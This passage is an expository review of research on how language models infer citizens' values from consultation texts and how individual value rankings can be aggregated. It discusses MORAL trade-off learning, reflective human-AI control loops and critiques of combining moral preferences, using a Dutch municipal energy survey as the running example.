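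This doesn't mean that Gemma identifies values better than people do, because the reference answers came from two other language models. The researchers kept only the texts on which those two models agreed, about a third of the texts both had labelled, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. The motivations in a real consultation would include ambiguous texts like those this selection removed. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and models draw from stories, annotators also agreed most when a text expressed a value explicitly and tended to disagree over abstract wording.

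The models' mistakes also went mostly in one direction, which could matter more to a municipality than their number. The models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases and made the opposite mistake in 2.9%. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that a demand for equal access could be misread as being about charitable care. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a program combines the rankings of a thousand citizens, but a one-sided mistake like this would lower the estimate of universalism across the whole population.

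On how individuals read values, the largest study here is by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*. They had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values. They then measured how similarly two raters ordered the values in the same post, using a correlation for which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

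| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model plus the person's answers to 25 calibration questions | 0.334 |

The calibration questions asked how strongly certain posts reflected certain values. Given a person's answers, the system predicted that person's reading better than another human's ratings did. All the correlations are low, partly because most posts express few values and a small change in one rating can change the order. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using the correlations only to compare methods.

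They also found that for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. They suggest that readers may project their own values onto what they read. If the annotators of the energy survey did the same, the citizens' rankings partly reflect the annotators' own priorities.

Models look more reliable when they are compared with the average reader. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which uses posts from the same dataset, a language model's error against the raters' consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for individual raters. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) cites such results as a reason to let a model judge which values a text expresses. But an average hides personal differences, so a model can predict it better than any one rater and still misread people who use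 words unusually. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) tries to preserve these differences with a model that learns hidden groups of annotators with different values and makes predictions for each group.

### What a citizen's correction can teach the model

In all these studies, readers interpreted texts that other people had written. Low agreement among them shows that outsiders often cannot tell from a few sentences what a writer meant, not that a motivation has no correct interpretation. This strengthens the case for using a consultation to ask citizens themselves, who are in a better position to say what they meant.

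The same findings make it less likely that one citizen's correction will help the model interpret what other citizens write. Suppose two residents write that the village should run its own wind turbine, but one means self-determination and the other means cooperation. Both can be right about their own text, but their corrections give the model two nearly identical training examples with different labels. More corrections would not remove this conflict, although they could train the model to treat such sentences as ambiguous and request clarification.

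A personal model like the kind Epstein and colleagues built might tell the two residents apart, but each would first have to answer calibration questions. Liscio and colleagues mention a more direct option for future work, having the agent ask whether it has ranked two values correctly. The answer would correct the ranking even if the model had misread the text.

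## From individual rankings to systems that answer to society

After estimating its residents' value rankings, Súdwest-Fryslân would still have to combine 876 of them to choose one energy policy, and different ways of combining them favour different people. Two research teams have tried combining the estimates from the energy survey. Siebert did not write either paper, though Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah co-wrote the first.

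### One compromise for everyone

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the compromise that lies closest to everyone's answers. First they combine the value-option matrices, which differ between citizens because the estimation methods have adjusted them to each person's motivations. Then they combine the rankings. Both steps minimise the same kind of distance, which for rankings is:

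distance = [sum over all citizens *i* and values *j* of *w*(*i*) × |*R*(*i*, *j*) − *S*(*j*)|^*p*]^(1/*p*)

*R*(*i*, *j*) is the position that citizen *i* gives to value *j*, *S*(*j*) is its position in the compromise, and *w*(*i*) is the citizen's weight. Finding the compromise is an ℓp-regression problem, which an existing algorithm can solve for any *p*. Choosing *p* means choosing an ethical principle, because a higher *p* makes large disagreements count for more.

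Suppose five citizens have equal weight, and three rank leadership first, one ranks it second and one ranks it fifth. At *p* = 1, the utilitarian setting, the compromise is the median, so leadership comes first. At *p* = 2, the compromise is the average, so leadership comes second. At *p* = ∞, the egalitarian setting, only the largest disagreement counts, so leadership comes third, halfway between its highest and lowest rankings.

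The egalitarian setting can give little guidance. Among hundreds of participants, each value probably comes first for someone and last for someone else, and the egalitarian compromise would then put all five values in third place. The matrices contain only ones and zeros, so the egalitarian entry is one half wherever any two citizens differ.

### Letting groups agree separately

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* that a single compromise may represent nobody well when people's values differ widely. Their method lets citizens form groups, each with its own agreement.

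A software agent represents each citizen. It holds the citizen's matrix and a set of weights, which add up to 1 and express how much each value matters. It also has limits on how far a group's matrix and weights may differ from its own. Two agents are linked when the distance between them is within both agents' limits. In each round, every agent moves towards the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards the citizen's original answers. Links form and break as the distances change. Agents that stay connected eventually hold the same matrix and weights, which become the group's agreement.

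The pull is stronger for values that a citizen cares about more. The loss from changing a weight is:

loss = ((group's weight − own weight) / (1 − own weight))²

If the group's weight for leadership differs from a citizen's own by 0.1, a citizen whose weight is 0.6 loses four times as much as one whose weight is 0.2.

The team tested the method on the 876 survey participants, using limits based on the distances between them. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, and looser ones produced eight, three and one. The team preferred eight groups, which fitted people almost as well as 45. One of the eight ranked becoming a major energy supplier first among the six policy options, and another ranked it last.

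They also scored Lera-Leri and colleagues' method on the same data, where 0 is a perfect match. For the matrices, the egalitarian compromise gave everyone a similar score, between −12.33 and −8. A matrix full of halves would produce similar scores, since one half is equally far from a one and a zero. Most people scored higher under the new method. The utilitarian compromise had the widest range of scores, including some very low ones.

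This comparison favours the new method because more groups will usually fit people better, and 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. The score is also the quantity that the new method maximises, while Lera-Leri and colleagues minimise a different distance. Nobody asked the participants how far they would concede, and the same limit applied to everyone. The team could have checked each group's ranking of the options against the points its members had given them, but the paper reports no such check.

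Even with eight agreements, the municipality still has to make a choice. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which would work if people with similar values live near one another. They also suggest using the groups to target election campaigns, which people who answered an energy consultation may not welcome.

### Teaching an agent a trade-off

A ranking does not show how much of one value to give up for another, and an AI system that acts for people has to make that trade-off whenever values conflict. In *MORAL* (2022), Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, including Siebert, proposed a way to learn such trade-offs using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward.

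In the first stage, several people demonstrate how to behave, and the system learns a separate reward function from each person. A second program tries to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own attempts, and the agent earns reward when its behaviour passes for the demonstrator's. In the second stage, the system adds the reward functions together:

total reward = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …

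To find the weights, the system starts by treating all permitted weights as equally likely and trains the agent on their average. Then it shows a person two of the agent's attempts and asks which is better. Weights that give the preferred attempt more reward become more likely, and training continues with the new average. Active learning selects the pair of attempts whose comparison should rule out the most weights.

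The first test used a simulated six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent earned reward for time spent at the extinguisher and learned from 50 demonstrations to help people. In the comparisons, saving more people always came first, and time at the extinguisher only broke ties. After ten comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. It needed 25 to match the stated priorities closely. In a larger test, the agent had to deliver packages, help people, clean tiles and avoid breaking vases, and it adapted to different priorities among these tasks.

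In both tests, programs rather than people gave the demonstrations and answered the comparisons by fixed rules, so neither test showed how the method handles someone who is unsure or changes their mind. The first test also had only one demonstrator, so it involved no disagreement between demonstrators. Even with several demonstrators, whoever answers the comparisons decides how much each demonstrator counts. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods cannot settle which values an agent ought to have. These small simulations are now mostly of historical interest, though later work on AI for people with differing values, such as *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), cites the paper.

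### Reflecting together

In MORAL, a person only demonstrates and compares. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) gives people a larger role. In its framework, a human and an AI agent regularly examine whether the system they form together still serves a value such as fairness, and they change the system if it does not.

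The framework adapts a control loop that engineers developed to let computer systems manage themselves. The loop has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and a shared knowledge base. Jonker and colleagues bring people back into the loop and build the knowledge base from wide reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. People using this method compare moral principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories about the world. When these conflict, they go back and forth, adjusting each until they all fit together. In a computer system, the principles could be rules or measurable indicators, and the judgements could be a collection of past decisions that people found morally acceptable. The background theories could describe limits on how people and machines process information.

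In the monitoring step, the agent collects data and calculates indicators, and the human adds information the agent lacks. Either can alert the other to a problem. They then analyse it together, each explaining the issue and checking that the other has understood. When they plan a response, they discuss what to change, who will do it and how they will monitor the result. Either can suggest bringing in outside expertise, but the human decides whom to add and must approve the final plan. The system logs the decision and the reasoning behind it. Finally, they carry out the plan and watch for problems the change may cause.

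The human has the final say because the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control can conflict. To keep tracking people's reasons, the system must monitor its surroundings and adapt. But if an agent adapted on its own, the people responsible would probably lose the understanding that tracing requires. Jonker and colleagues also doubt that agents can interpret values with enough sensitivity to context.

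People cannot do all the reflection themselves either, since nobody can follow a fraud detection system that analyses thousands of records a second. But relying on the agent's indicators to notice problems weakens the human's final say, because a person may never get to decide about a problem that the indicators miss.

The chapter illustrates the framework with a person who negotiates with an AI agent's help and wants a fair outcome. Fairness could mean equity (benefits in proportion to what each side put in), equality (the same benefit for both) or need (more for the side that needs it more). In an example with three possible deals, the first is worth 0.8 to the user and 0.4 to the other side, the second is worth 0.6 to each, and the third is worth 0.4 to the user and 0.8 to the other side. Equity favours the first deal if the user put in twice as much, equality favours the second, and need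 favours the third if the other side's need is twice as great. All three have the same total value, so maximising the total would not decide between them.

The user in the chapter is better off than the other side and chooses need. The agent highlights deals that balance the benefits against each side's needs and helps the user bid for them. The other side rejects an offer that clearly favours it. The agent concludes that the other side wants equality and shows the user the evidence. When the user asks, the other side says that an unequal deal is unacceptable, and the user realises that the generous offer has hurt the other side's pride. The user solves this by adding a job that the other side can do in return, so the deal meets the other side's needs and benefits both equally.

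The agent detects the pattern in the bids, and the user then learns what it means through a conversation that the agent cannot follow. The rejection could also have meant that the agent's estimate of the other side's preferences was wrong. The same kind of ambiguity arose with the profiling agent in the ultimatum game.

The example is hypothetical, and the chapter reports no experiment. One part, the Pocket Negotiator, already exists. It helps users work out both sides' preferences, suggests bids and records offers, but none of its bidding strategies contains a definition of fairness that the program could explain to a user. The disambiguation strategy from the energy survey resembles the first half of the loop, but it was tested without citizens.

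### Objections from Siebert's own group

Some of the most direct criticism of using people's preferences to guide machines comes from papers that Siebert and Jonker co-wrote with Sietze Kuilman, whose doctorate they supervised. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a machine decides what is right by combining many people's moral views. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about a driverless car with failing brakes, and selected 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas.

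They turned six ethical principles into rules, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who cross legally, and calculated how often each person's choices followed each rule. They then divided the 100 seats of an imaginary parliament in proportion to each principle's average support. The parliament voted on the dilemmas by majority, by letting the largest group decide, or by a form of Borda voting in which each member gave every option 1, 0 or −1 points. Members could use the zero to abstain when their principle favoured neither option.

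Borda voting seemed to do well at respecting principles and avoiding violations, but Kuilman and colleagues decline to call it an improvement. A vote can only reflect what developers have formalised. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was left out of the vote because it is hard to turn into a rule. The survey allowed only two choices, each with certain deaths, while a real car would face uncertain outcomes and perhaps other options. People whose moral outlook does not break down into separate features are also poorly represented.

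Even if the parliament picks the right principle, the machine may misapply it. For example, it may learn to recognise a legal crossing by whether someone is halfway across the road, and then protect people because they are halfway across rather than because they are crossing legally. Good average performance also does not show that the car will behave acceptably in a rare case. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that concentrating on voting rules is premature, because researchers first need better grounds for the principles and a way to check that a machine follows them.

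The paper does not discuss the energy survey, but its objections apply there too. A resident whose main concern is not among the five values is as unrepresented as a believer in virtue ethics in the parliament. The survey work is less vulnerable in one respect, because its values came from what citizens wrote, while Kuilman and colleagues chose the principles themselves. They also inferred people's principles from choices alone. Someone who saves five adults instead of a dog follows both the rule to save the most lives and the rule to save the most human lives, so the choice does not show which one mattered. Their criticism weakens the case for using a combined ranking to decide what a municipality or a machine should do. It applies much less to a ranking that a council uses as a summary of what participants said and then debates.

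Kuilman, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, ask how designers can know which reasons matter. They start from the claim that theories of value alignment require designers to build in the relevant values or reasons but rarely explain how to recognise them. They apply this criticism to technical methods, including MORAL, and to methods that involve users. *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman's doctoral thesis (2025), reprints the paper as a chapter.

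The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still working through irrelevant ones. System designers face the same difficulty, since they cannot list every relevant fact in advance or consider everything. They also have to decide whose view of relevance counts. Recommendation systems, for instance, mostly target adults, although children use them too.

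The proposed remedy is to let the people affected by a system contest it throughout its life, and to ensure that their objections lead to changes. Designers can change the data and circumstances the system takes into account, the goal set for it, or the patterns it can detect. If a hiring program discriminates against women, the fault may lie in any or all of these.

Applied to the energy survey, this would let residents challenge more than the label on a sentence. They could object that fair burden-sharing is missing from the list of values, that the municipality should not use a utilitarian compromise, or that the value-option matrix ignores most of the differences in how often people mentioned a value. The disambiguation strategy does not cover any of these objections.

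Contestation would therefore complement the estimates, but designers would still decide how to respond to an objection, and the paper has no rule for cases where two people want opposite changes. It also reports no test of the idea. People who object may not be typical, so a municipality would still need something like the survey to find out how many other residents agree with them.
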